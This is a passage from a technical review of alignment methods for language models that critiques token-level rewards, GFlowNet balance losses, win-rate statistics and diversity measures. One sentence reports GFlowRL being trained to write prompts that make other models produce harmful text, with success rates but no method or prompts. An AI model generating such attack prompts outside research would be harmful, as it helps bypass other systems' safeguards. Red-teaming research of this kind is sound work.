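Tokens that score below a threshold $\theta$ get no reward. The others get $+S_t$ in a chosen answer and $-S_t$ in a rejected one. For an answer of four tokens with gaps of 0.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 1.6, the average gap is 1. With a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are:

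| Gap | Score | Reward if the answer was chosen | Reward if it was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The experiments used a temperature of 0.5, at which the third token also passes, with a score of 0.54. At this temperature, a token passes if its gap is at least 27% of the average. If gaps followed an exponential distribution, about three quarters of all tokens would get a reward, so the signal may be less sparse than the threshold suggests. Dividing by the average also removes the overall size of the gaps between the two prompts, so gaps a hundred times smaller would give the same rewards.

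The gap has no sign, so the direction of the reward depends only on the label of the whole answer. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.02 under the helpful prompt and 0.15 under the unhelpful one. Its gap is 2.0, and in a chosen answer it gets a reward of 0.96, although it is more typical of an unhelpful reply. LLMdoctor could therefore reward the remark about mayonnaise as a weapon in the chosen answer on beef patties, and penalise a good suggestion in a rejected answer. TIS-DPO, which can also contrast two prompts, keeps the sign that LLMdoctor discards, so it gives less weight to a token in a chosen answer if that token is more typical of an unhelpful reply.

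The prompts also affect what the gap measures. The unhelpful prompt tells the model that it is "LazyBot", which loses points for explanations, examples and context and gains them for brief replies. The two prompts therefore differ mostly in the effort they ask for. Anthropic's dialogues also reflect judgements about harm, and a dangerous instruction need not look lazy, so its tokens may get little or no reward.

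Shen and colleagues justify the gap on theoretical grounds, arguing that tokens with large gaps contribute most to the KL divergence between the two prompted models. But a token's contribution also depends on how likely it is. A token with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 under the two models has a gap of 2.3 and contributes 0.0002, while one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 has a gap of 0.59 and contributes 0.53.

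### The objection to spreading one score over all tokens

Shen and colleagues designed this stage to avoid a problem they see in GenARM, which learns token scores from a single preference between whole answers. They argue that such a model has to distribute a fixed total reward over the tokens, and may give high rewards to words like "and" or "the" just to reach that total.

This can happen in training, because the pairwise loss pushes on every token after the two answers diverge. But the objective does not require it. The objective fixes only the difference between the two totals, so a model can meet it by changing the scores of a few important tokens. In the running example, for instance, the exact log-ratio rewards are zero for both tokens after b. The case study that contrasts LLMdoctor's clean signal with GenARM's diffuse one uses a simulated GenARM signal, so it illustrates the objection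 but does not test it.

### Why the balance loss can ignore the rewards

In the second stage, the doctor learns to write text whose probabilities agree with a flow $F(s) = Q(s)\,V(s)$. The prefix score $Q(s)$ is a positive number derived from the token rewards so far. The value $V(s)$ is an extra output of the doctor, learned along with its policy $\pi_{\text{doc}}$. The loss for one answer adds up the squared errors over all its segments:

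$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SubTB}} = \sum_{m<n}\left(\log\frac{Q(s_n)V(s_n)}{Q(s_m)V(s_m)} - \sum_{t=m}^{n-1}\log\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right)^2.$$

Shen and colleagues say that this expands the preference signal from one comparison per answer to a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the answer's length. But Madan and colleagues point out that the conditions hold for all segments exactly when they hold for single tokens. The extra comparisons can make training steadier, but they add no information about what raters preferred.

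A more serious problem is that every policy can bring this loss to zero. Take any policy, let $P(s)$ be the probability that it writes the partial text $s$, and set

$$V(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}.$$

The flow is then $P(s)$, and the ratio of the flows at the two ends of a segment equals the product of the token probabilities between them, so every error is zero. In the running example, a policy that picks each token by a coin flip writes a as the first token half the time. A value of 0.25 balances the flow if the rewards make $Q = 2$ at a, and a value of 50 does if they make $Q = 0.01$, so the policy needn't change in either case.

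Madan and colleagues' original loss avoids this by replacing the flow at the end of the text with the terminal reward, which the model cannot adjust. Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) prove in *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* that, even with this reward fixed, every policy has flow estimates that balance on average over its own texts, so the condition must hold for each text individually. For the coin-flip policy at $\beta = 1$, a log flow of 0.347 at a leaves an error of −0.347 on ac and +0.347 on ad. The errors average to zero but their squares do not, so a squared loss still makes c more likely.

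Neither of the two losses printed in LLMdoctor ties the flow at the end of a sequence to a reward. Shen and colleagues mention that GFlowNets typically do this, and their proof that the method preserves diversity assumes it. They also give no formula for turning token rewards into $Q$.

### What the value loss adds

A second loss gives the rewards a way to act on the policy. If $a_w$ is a better next token than $a_l$ after the text $s$, the loss is

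$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - [V(s,a_w) - V(s,a_l)]\big),$$

where $V(s,a)$ is the value after adding token $a$. The experiments set the margin $\gamma$ to 0.1 and gave this loss a weight of 0.1. When both losses are zero, the policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{doc}}(a_l \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a_w)\,V(s,a_w)}{Q(s,a_l)\,V(s,a_l)} > \frac{Q(s,a_w)}{Q(s,a_l)}.$$

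The rewards therefore set a minimum for how strongly the doctor prefers the better token, but no maximum. The margin does not limit the preference either, because multiplying every value by the same constant leaves the balance loss unchanged. For example, if the minimum is 2 to 1, a doctor that prefers the better token by a million to one still satisfies both losses, so the exact solution does not rule out the collapse that the method is supposed to avoid.

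The minimum may itself be weak. Shen and colleagues derive $Q$ at position $t$ from the rewards of tokens before $t$. Taken literally, this leaves out the newest token, so $Q$ is the same for $a_w$ and $a_l$, and the doctor only has to assign $a_w$ a higher probability than $a_l$. The value loss also needs two tokens that follow the same text. A preference pair contains such tokens only at the point where its answers diverge, and the paper does not explain how to compare tokens elsewhere.

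Another constraint makes the two losses hard to combine. Because no probability exceeds 1, the flow can never rise from one token to the next. If $Q$ were the exponential of the summed rewards, a token with a reward of 0.96 would multiply $Q$ by 2.6, and $V$ would have to fall by at least that factor. Over 100 tokens with a probability of one half each, the flow falls by a factor of about $10^{30}$. If $Q$ is close to 1 at the end, the flow at the start would have to be around $10^{29}$ for a value near the end to exceed a margin of 0.1. This would not be a problem if the network predicted $\log V$ and the margin were applied to that, but the published formula applies the margin to $V$.

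In practice, the rewards could also have an effect because of the network's limits. If the values start out nearly constant and change slowly, the balance loss first pulls the token probabilities towards the ratios of $Q$. The result would then depend on how fast each part of the network learns and when training stops.

### What an end condition would and would not fix

Given a terminal reward $R(y)$, a perfectly trained doctor model would generate each answer with probability proportional to $R(y)$, as the diversity proof claims. But the sign of each token reward comes from the answer's label, so token rewards exist only for labelled answers, and $R$ is undefined for any new text.

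The target would also lack the reference policy, which normally keeps most of the probability off nonsensical text. If $R$ were the exponential of the summed token rewards, rewards of at most 1 per token would be far too small to make up for its absence, so the doctor's fluency would have to come from its starting point.

The proof then bounds the doctor's entropy from below by $\log(\sum_y R(y) / \max_y R(y))$, which is positive whenever more than one answer has a positive reward. This bound is correct but very weak. For the running example's target at $\beta = 0.1$, where ac has 99.9% of the probability, it is 0.001 nats. The same bound holds for KL-regularised training with the same target.

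### Guiding the frozen model

In the third stage, the system samples each token from a product of the two models' probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{patient}}(a \mid s)\;\pi_{\text{doc}}(a \mid s)^{\eta}.$$

The main experiments used a guidance strength $\eta$ of 0.8. The decoding formula is GenARM's with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$, so generation should take a similar amount of time. *GenARM* (2024) reports 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens with two 7-billion-parameter models. Transfer-Q, which drafts a continuation for each candidate token before choosing one, took 131 seconds.

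Developers can also combine several doctors. Shen and colleagues trained one doctor for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, varied their weights, and plotted the resulting scores. LLMdoctor offered a better trade-off between the two goals than every method they compared it with, including some that need retraining for each new balance. Using separate contrasted prompts for harmlessness also avoids measuring harm with a prompt about laziness.

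LLMdoctor also argues that reward-guided methods have a ceiling, because the large model ends up imitating the small one. This happens as the guidance strength grows without limit, but it also happens under LLMdoctor's own formula. At moderate strengths, the large model still contributes its own knowledge under either method.

Multiplying two similar distributions also narrows the output, even if the doctor has learned nothing. If the doctor and the patient assign identical probabilities, a strength of 0.8 raises each probability to the power 1.8, equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.56. If there are only two possible tokens, one with a probability of 75% rises to 88%. GenARM's experiments used a strength of 1, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 when the two models' probabilities are identical. Dividing the doctor's probabilities by those of its starting model, as the log-ratio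 rewards do, would remove this effect.

### Win rates

The main test ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 prompts from Anthropic's dialogues, with GPT-4o as judge. Each win scores 1 and each tie scores one half.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score | Printed error | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMdoctor against DPO | 57.8% | 6.4% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 0.30 | 2.7 |
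| LLMdoctor against GenARM | 58.5% | 7.2% | 34.3% | 62.1% | 0.32 | 2.7 |
| GenARM against DPO | 49.6% | 5.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 0.32 | 2.8 |

The last column is based on the test's 300 prompts. The scores of individual prompts have a standard deviation of about 0.47, and dividing by the square root of 300 gives a standard error of 0.027, or 2.7 points. The printed errors are far too small to describe how the result would vary with other prompts, but they may describe variation between repeated judgements of the same answers. *GenARM*'s own table has similarly small errors, and its win, tie and loss rates are all whole multiples of 1/900, as three judgements of each of 300 prompts would give.

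LLMdoctor's leads over DPO and GenARM hold after this correction, at about four standard errors each. Its larger leads over the weaker methods also hold, such as 76.0% against ARGS, which scores candidate tokens with a reward model built for whole answers. GenARM's lead over DPO does not hold.

The seven comparisons among the older methods look sound, since each is within 1.2 points of the matching result in *GenARM*. Results from two independent samples of 300 prompts would usually differ by more, so the two tests probably share prompts or answers.

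Answer length is a bigger concern than sampling error. The judge's criteria include depth and detail, and LLMdoctor's contrasted prompts reward tokens that separate thorough replies from lazy ones. Answers can also run to 512 tokens, compared with 128 in *GenARM*'s test. Without the answer lengths, we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from longer answers.

A separate test on AlpacaEval 2 did correct for length. A 7-billion-parameter doctor guided patients of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with token rewards from the smallest patient. At 70 billion, LLMdoctor won 82.5% of comparisons with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, and the large model trained with DPO won 82.0%. On the benchmark's 805 prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that LLMdoctor surpasses DPO at every size, but the 0.5-point gap at 70 billion is too small to support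 that. Matching DPO is still useful, because LLMdoctor did so without training the large model.

### Ablations

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Variant | Score against DPO | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLMdoctor | 61.0% | 0.47 |
| Without the value loss | 58.2% | 0.43 |
| Without the sparsity threshold | 56.6% | 0.46 |
| Without subtrajectory balance | 53.2% | 0.34 |
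| Without flow-guided rewards | 52.8% | 0.25 |

If the sampling errors were independent, the difference between two of these scores would have a standard error of about 3.9 points. The two largest drops, of about 8 points, are about twice that, while the drops from removing the threshold or the value loss could be due to chance. Using the same prompts for every variant probably reduces the error, but the paper gives no paired results.

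The variant without the value loss trains the doctor only on the balance loss, which the doctor can satisfy without learning anything from the rewards. This variant still beats DPO by almost three standard errors, while ordinary decoding from the unguided model did far worse, losing to LLMdoctor about nine times in ten. So the rewards almost certainly influenced the doctor, through an end condition missing from the formulas or through the way the network learns.

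The variant without subtrajectory balance scores lower, but this is weaker evidence for subtrajectory balance than it appears. The variant trains only on the value loss, which changes the doctor's token probabilities only through the layers they share with the value output. The lower score therefore shows that the token probabilities need training, but a fair test of subtrajectory balance would train them on the same rewards with another loss, such as a weighted DPO loss.

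The variant without flow-guided rewards replaces both the token rewards and the balance loss with a regression on log-probability differences. It loses the most diversity, but because it makes both changes at once, the drop can't be attributed to either one alone. None of the variants restores the sign of the gap, so they don't test the most questionable step in the scoring, which is dropping that sign.

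Shen and colleagues also offer evidence that the doctor gives useful guidance from the start of an answer. They compared how strongly each method preferred the actual next token to the base model's most likely alternative. LLMdoctor's signal stayed high over the first ten or so tokens, while the signals of DPO and GenARM started low and climbed. But they rescaled each method's signal by its own minimum and maximum, so the heights of the curves can't be compared between methods, and a single extreme value would change the height of a whole curve.

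### A diversity score without a definition

LLMdoctor combines the highest win rate with high diversity in Shen and colleagues' plot, and DPO has the lowest diversity. They do not define the measure. They follow the evaluation protocol of *ARGS* (2024), which defines diversity for a single answer $y$ as

$$\text{diversity}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences in } y},$$

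where "words" may be tokens. An answer that never repeats a two-word sequence scores 1, and one that repeats itself scores less. A model could therefore write the same fluent answer to a prompt every time and still get a perfect score. In *ARGS*, the greedy version of the method, which involves no random sampling and so always gives the same answer, scored 0.67.

LLMdoctor's results suggest that it used a measure of this kind. ARGS is among the more diverse methods in the plot, and its settings match those of the greedy version in the original comparisons. If ARGS was greedy here too, its repeated answers to a prompt would have been identical, and a measure of variety across them would have been zero. The appendix also calls the score lexical variety.

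The full model scores 0.47 in the ablations but 0.88 in a test of different thresholds, even though the threshold (0.5) and win rate (61.0%) are the same. The plot shows LLMdoctor at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 but each competitor at only one point, so it does not show how much diversity the competitors would gain from a higher temperature.

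## Training on a fixed dataset or on fresh samples

GDPO and LLMdoctor apply balance losses to data collected before training. These losses work with answers from any policy, but they can only correct the answers in the dataset. The alternative is to train on new answers from the current policy, which requires a reward that can score any text on demand.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Suppose bc and bd never appear in the data for the four-answer example. Trajectory balance then imposes two conditions, $Z\,\pi(ac) = 1$ and $Z\,\pi(ad) = 0.5$. They fix the probability of c after a at 2/3, but they fix only the product of $Z$ and the probability of a, at 1.5. All of these solutions have zero loss:

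| Learned $Z$ | Starts with a | Starts with b |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 (correct) | 75% | 25% |
| 15 | 10% | 90% |

The data also doesn't determine the split between c and d after b. Knowing the correct $Z$ would fix the total probability of b at 25%, but not how it divides between bc and bd. We can't compute $Z$ from the data anyway, because its sum includes the two missing answers.

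The details of the optimiser then determine the result. For example, suppose a model has a separate score for each token and starts from the reference policy with $Z = 1$. If $\log Z$ and the token scores have the same learning rate, the trained model produces $a$ 66% of the time. If the learning rate for $\log Z$ is ten times higher, this falls to 53%.

Preference labels determine even less, because each pair fixes only a ratio between two answers. Comparing ac with ad and bc with bd covers all four answers but doesn't determine how a compares with b as the first token. If a dataset has one pair per prompt, the labels fix only one ratio for each, and everything else depends on how the model generalises from other prompts.

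Fawkes and Hartford state that learning from another policy's samples formally requires those samples to cover every answer the target can produce. A target that includes a language model's reference policy gives some probability to every text, so no finite dataset meets this condition.

In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) show how much coverage can matter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24, a task with about 6,400 solutions, which a program can list. With trajectory balance and a replay buffer that favours high-reward samples, the model wrote about 5 different solutions. With the same loss and a buffer drawn from the complete list, it wrote 5,198, and accuracy fell only from 100% to 92%.

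### Step rewards from recorded trajectories

Developers with fixed data often train a reward model on it and let the GFlowNet query that model about new objects. The reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar objects then reach the policy through the gradients. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Proxy*, avoid this with Trajectory-Distilled GFlowNet (TD-GFN), which uses trajectories, the step-by-step records of how each object was built:

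1. Resample the trajectories in proportion to their final rewards, so that they resemble an expert's work.
2. Apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. A policy learns to imitate the trajectories while a classifier learns to tell its steps from the recorded ones. If the classifier gives a step a probability $D$ of being recorded, the step's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$.
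3. Remove steps with unusually low rewards from the set of allowed steps.
4. Pick recorded objects in proportion to their final rewards, trace a route from each back to the start, favouring steps with high rewards, and train the GFlowNet on these routes.

The loss in the last stage uses only the recorded final rewards, so an error in a step reward can change which routes the GFlowNet trains on but not the reward used for an object.

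Chen and colleagues tested TD-GFN on a grid, antimicrobial peptides and drug-like molecules. None of these main tasks involved language. On the grid, it found all 16 high-reward regions from a dataset that contained only six of them. On molecules, its best 1,000 samples averaged a reward of 6.81, compared with 6.64 for a GFlowNet that queried a learned reward model, and TD-GFN needed about one-sixteenth as many training trajectories.

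The method offers much less for text. According to its theory, recorded behaviour determines step rewards only up to shaping, the same ambiguity that affects DPO's token rewards. Chen and colleagues resolve it by normalising over the possible parents of each partial object, which makes the ideal step reward the logarithm of the backward probability. In text, each prefix has only one parent, so that probability is always 1 and the ideal reward is zero for every token. This leaves nothing to prune and only one route to trace back. If the classifier learns unequal rewards anyway, pruning depends on an arbitrary choice of shaping. Pruning is also riskier in text, because deleting one token after a prefix deletes every answer that continues that way, whereas a molecule may still be reachable by another route.

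Preference pairs also lack the numerical rewards that the resampling needs. If labels of 1 and 0 were used as rewards, the method would train only on the chosen answers. The idea worth keeping is to select training data using uncertain step rewards while basing the loss on recorded judgements.

### FlowRL

Fresh samples are easiest to use when a program can check the answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied trajectory balance to mathematics and programming, sampling eight answers to each prompt. Their loss is

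$$\mathcal{L} = w\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \kappa\,\hat r(x,y)\right)^2.$$

A small network $Z_\phi$ predicts the normaliser from the prompt. The reward $\hat r$ is the answer's score minus the average for its group of eight, divided by the group's standard deviation. The constant $\kappa$ is 15. The weight $w$ corrects for the small difference between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the answers, and clipping keeps $w$ close to 1.

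Dividing by the answer length $|y|$ keeps gradients from exploding on solutions of up to 8,000 tokens, but it also changes the target. Setting the error to zero gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,|y|\,(\kappa \hat r - \log Z)}.$$

The reward's effect on the log-probability grows with the length of the answer. In the running example, where every answer has two tokens, this loss with $\kappa = 1$ and unnormalised rewards has the same target as KL-regularised training with $\beta = 0.5$, so ac gets 73% instead of 50%. For solutions of 1,000 tokens and $\kappa = 15$, the equivalent KL strength is 1/15,000. Such a target gives wrong answers almost no probability and keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers of equal length.

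The baselines were PPO and two methods that train no value network, REINFORCE++ and GRPO, the second of which scores each answer relative to its group. The mathematics figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem:

| Method | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 32B model | Codeforces rating, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.02 | 22.68 | 887 |
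| REINFORCE++ | 31.52 | 27.14 | 1,208 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 43.25 | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 38.34 | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 48.39 | 1,549 |

The gains are uneven. On AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the 7B model scored 54.5 with FlowRL and 64.5 with GRPO. FlowRL's higher averages come mostly from the MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad benchmarks.

Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by having GPT-4o-mini rate the variety of solutions to AIME competition problems. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the most varied baseline. But FlowRL solved fewer than a quarter of these problems at either model size, so most of the rated solutions were wrong. The rating therefore doesn't measure how many correct methods the model can produce.

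In an ablation, removing the importance weights $w$ lowered the 7B model's average from 35.63 to 26.71. This qualifies the claim that balance losses need no importance weights. The weights don't change the optimum of an exact balance loss, but they do affect how a short training run approaches it.

### Removing the learned normaliser

*GFlowRL* (Microsoft Research, July 2026) argues that FlowRL's normaliser network can't learn its task in time. The policy starts from a trained model with billions of parameters, while the network starts from random values and has a few hundred updates to learn a different quantity for every prompt. Replacing the network's output with random numbers left average accuracy slightly higher, at 36.19. In FlowRL's public training logs, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps.

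The random-number result makes sense for fresh samples, where $\log Z$ multiplies the average gradient of the log-probability. That average is zero because probabilities always add up to 1, so any number that doesn't depend on the sampled answer changes the noise in the update but not its average.

On a fixed dataset that average is generally not zero, so a wrong normaliser shifts the result. With data only on ac and ad, holding $Z$ at 4 lowers the probability of a to 37.5%, and holding $Z$ at 1 raises that probability to 100%. The finding that the normaliser is unnecessary therefore doesn't apply to offline training.

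GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the $G$ answers in the group:

$$\widehat{\log Z} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\kappa\, r(x,y_i) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote them. No gradient passes through this estimate. It is too low until training converges, by an amount equal to the KL divergence from the target. In the running example at $\kappa = 1$, samples from the reference policy give 0.520 on average, while the correct value is 0.693. For fresh samples, the error is harmless for the same reason that random numbers were.

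The same idea does work on a preference pair if we average over its two answers under the current policy. The squared loss then depends only on how closely the difference between their log-ratios matches the difference between their scaled rewards. If every pair has the same reward difference, this is the loss of IPO, a method related to DPO and one of GDPO's baselines.

GFlowRL also clips the error at the start of each update to limit the effect of any single answer. On the 7B model, it reached 40.92 in mathematics and a Codeforces rating of 1,646. The scores for FlowRL and the other baselines exactly match those in the earlier paper, so they probably come from there rather than from new runs.

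Clipping may explain more of the gain than the new normaliser. Without clipping, accuracy was 37.02, only 0.8 points above FlowRL with random numbers. That comparison may exaggerate the effect of clipping, because the ablations supposedly ran for 100 steps, and the full method scored 38.2 in another ablation with the same settings. The paper also reports that an earlier loss, which minimises the variance of the errors within a group, barely improved on the starting model. For samples from the current policy, that loss has the same gradient as a squared loss with the group average subtracted. Its small improvement suggests that the other parts of GFlowRL matter a great deal.

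The method does scale further. On mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, FlowRL failed to converge:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 74.52 | 75.78 | 78.32 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 81.29 | 82.40 | 83.35 |

The larger GFlowRL run took 30 steps, compared with 100 for GRPO. FlowRL also failed to converge when trained to write prompts that make other models produce harmful text, while GFlowRL succeeded on 82.5% of one benchmark and 79.5% of another. The previous best method reached 80.1% and 75.0%.

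On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model rated diversity at 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. GFlowRL keeps FlowRL's division by length, which the paper calls a mild approximation that stops mattering when answers have similar lengths. Similar lengths do remove the bias between long and short answers, but the target is still much sharper than the one the formula gives without the division.

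### Changing the penalty for omissions

The batch average also works with other losses. Fawkes and Hartford organise theirs by a parameter $\alpha$ that runs from mode-covering at 0 to mode-seeking at 1, where the loss is ordinary trajectory balance. For an error $\Delta = \log(\pi/\pi^*)$, the standard α-divergences give

$$\ell_\alpha(\Delta) = \frac{e^{-(1-\alpha)\Delta} - 1 + (1-\alpha)\Delta}{(1-\alpha)^2},$$

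which approaches $\tfrac12\Delta^2$ as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

| $\alpha$ | Loss on an answer 250 times too rare | Loss on an answer 250 times too common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 7 |
| 0 | 243 | 5 |

$\alpha$ sets which errors matter most while the policy still differs from the target, so a low value is useful when the policy has begun to lose answers that the target contains. Unlike the KL strength $\beta$, $\alpha$ doesn't change the target.

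On a fixed dataset, the losses keep the same optimum if the data has sufficient coverage, but their gradients no longer match those of the corresponding divergences. A low $\alpha$ would still heavily penalise a model for giving too little probability to an answer in the dataset, including a rejected answer that should have some probability. It has no effect on answers missing from the dataset.

### Collapse onto a few openings

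The 24 task exposed another problem with trajectory balance, which scores only complete answers. A few successful samples repeatedly reinforce the same opening tokens, and the model stops sampling other openings. Wang and colleagues call this prefix collapse and found that it often occurs with a bias towards answers that are too short or too long.

Subtrajectory balance gives earlier feedback, but the version for language models that estimates flows from the probability of stopping does not constrain the overall scale of the stopping probabilities. Each condition compares these probabilities at two points in a text, so dividing both by the same huge number does not change the loss. On the 24 task, the log-probability of stopping fell to about −80, and only 23% of the model's expressions were correct. GDPO uses the single-token form of this loss, so it has the same flaw, although the problem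 does not appear in its short answers.

Rooted absorbed prefix Trajectory Balance (RapTB) keeps trajectory balance and adds a term for every prefix. Let $\Delta_k$ be the trajectory balance error if the text stopped after $k$ tokens, and let $u_k$ be the task reward for stopping there. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \Delta_n^2 + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(\Delta_k - \Delta_0 + u_k - \tilde u_k)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k}.$$

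Subtracting $\Delta_0$ removes $Z$. The target $\tilde u_k$ blends the highest reward from position $k$ onwards with a smoothed combination of those rewards, so an opening is credited for the rewards that follow it. Gradients from the added term don't change the stopping probabilities. The added term is generally nonzero at the correct solution, so it can move the policy away from that solution, but the possible error shrinks with $\eta$.

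Wang and colleagues also replace the usual replay buffer with SubM, which selects samples for their quality, their coverage of different kinds of answer, and their range of lengths. The number of different solutions to the 24 task separates the effects of loss and data:

| Source of replayed answers | Trajectory balance | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| High-reward samples | 5 | 247 |
| SubM | 642 | 1,337 |
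| Complete list of solutions | 5,198 | 5,221 |

The new loss helps when coverage is poor but barely changes the count when the data are complete. Better replay alone helps ordinary trajectory balance more than the new loss does.

With molecules of up to 15 tokens, 86% of the valid samples from trajectory balance had five tokens or fewer. RapTB with SubM reduced that to 9% and raised the average drug-likeness score from 0.72 to 0.85. The combination also worked for generating molecules with models of up to 32 billion parameters.

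The results are less conclusive on the language test, which involves writing a sentence from given concepts. RapTB with SubM had the best score for overlap with human sentences, 33.2, but RapTB alone scored 11.8, well below subtrajectory balance at 24.4. The combined method also made stopping over 100 times as likely as it was under the reference model.

RapTB would be hard to apply to preference pairs because it needs a reward for every prefix, and raters judge only finished answers. Partial sums of log-ratio rewards could supply these prefix rewards, but their values depend on the choice of shaping. SubM is easier to transfer because it needs only a quality score and a measure of similarity between answers.

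### From checkable answers to human comparisons

An arithmetic checker scores even new expressions correctly, but a reward model fitted to preference pairs has to extrapolate. If none of the answers in those pairs starts with b, the model might give bc the same reward as ac. Training on fresh samples at $\beta = 1$ would then make b the first token 45% of the time instead of 25%. Fresh samples let the policy train on the reward model's score for bc, but this doesn't help if the score is wrong.

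FlowRL's reward normalisation also suits checkable answers better than matters of opinion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the reward gap between two answers depends on what share of raters prefer the better one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this information. In a group of two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the other −1, whether raters split 51 to 49 or 80 to 20. GFlowRL's formula avoids this problem by using the original reward.

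Sending some of the fresh samples to raters is a more reliable way to use them. If the dataset already has enough comparisons of ac with ad and of bc with bd, comparing ac with bc gives the missing ratio between a and b, and all four target probabilities follow. SubM's selection rule could help choose which new answers to send.

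## Measuring diversity against quality

The diversity claims for the methods above are based on different measures. Kwon and colleagues measured distances between sentence embeddings for GDPO, the FlowRL experiments used a judge model's ratings, and the RapTB experiments counted different solutions to a puzzle. A method can improve on one measure while getting worse on another, and bad answers can also raise the score on most measures.

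### What each measure counts

Distinct-n pools several answers and divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. It treats a paraphrase as new content. It also favours short answers. A variant, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), tries to correct for length. For $U$ different sequences among $T$ in total, and a vocabulary of size $V$,

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}.$$

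The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary, assuming all items are equally likely. This assumption makes the correction very small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and $T = 1{,}600$, the denominator is 1,587, so EAD is within 1% of plain distinct-n. Real text repeats common words far more often than uniform draws would, so most of the length bias remains.

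Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between answers to the same prompt, usually by counting shared sequences of up to four words, so it can't detect paraphrases.

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Summed over an answer and averaged over the policy's samples, it equals the entropy of the distribution over whole answers:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

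Token-level entropy is exact, but it counts a choice between two synonyms as much as a choice between two ideas. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect token-level diversity and the diversity of finished outputs differently. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024 as supervised fine-tuning continued, while the gain in mathematics accuracy from allowing several attempts instead of one rose from 13.7 to 15.3 points and then fell to 11.2. That gain also depends on the model's skill, so it doesn't measure diversity alone.

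Embedding distance is the average cosine distance between answers' Sentence-BERT vectors. It stays low for many paraphrases, but it also rises when answers go off topic. The Vendi Score converts the similarities between these vectors into an effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all $K$ answers are identical and $K$ if they are completely unrelated. Another measure uses a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) to check whether answers imply or contradict one another.

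A judge or classifier can also group the answers that mean the same thing and count the groups. The count depends on how fine the grouping is, and each piece of nonsense usually forms a group of its own. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only the meanings of valid answers:

$$\text{Div}(y_1,\dots,y_K) = \frac{\text{number of different meanings among the valid answers}}{K}.$$

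They applied this idea to 108 programming tasks that specify an input format but no goal. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs have the same meaning if all their outputs match. This avoids relying on a judge model, but the standard for quality is low, since a program that does something pointless counts as valid.

Because the count depends on the number of samples, Shypula and colleagues adopted a pairwise version for programs. As printed, the formula assigns the maximum distance to any pair with one valid and one invalid program. A model that writes the same valid program 32 times scores 0. If it instead writes that program 16 times and 16 programs that crash, it scores 0.52, so errors can raise a score that should penalise them.

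### Three models ranked in opposite orders

Suppose we ask three models for something to do on a rainy afternoon, and each gives one of four answers, all equally often.

- The paraphrasing model writes "Try baking some bread", "Make a fresh loaf", "You could bake bread" and "Bake yourself a loaf".
- The varied model writes "You could bake bread", "You could visit museums", "You could play chess" and "You could watch films".
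- The noisy model writes "Purple seven under which", "Lamp quickly of Tuesday", "Gravel sings nine because" and "Onward spoon the blue".

| Measure | Paraphrasing | Varied | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
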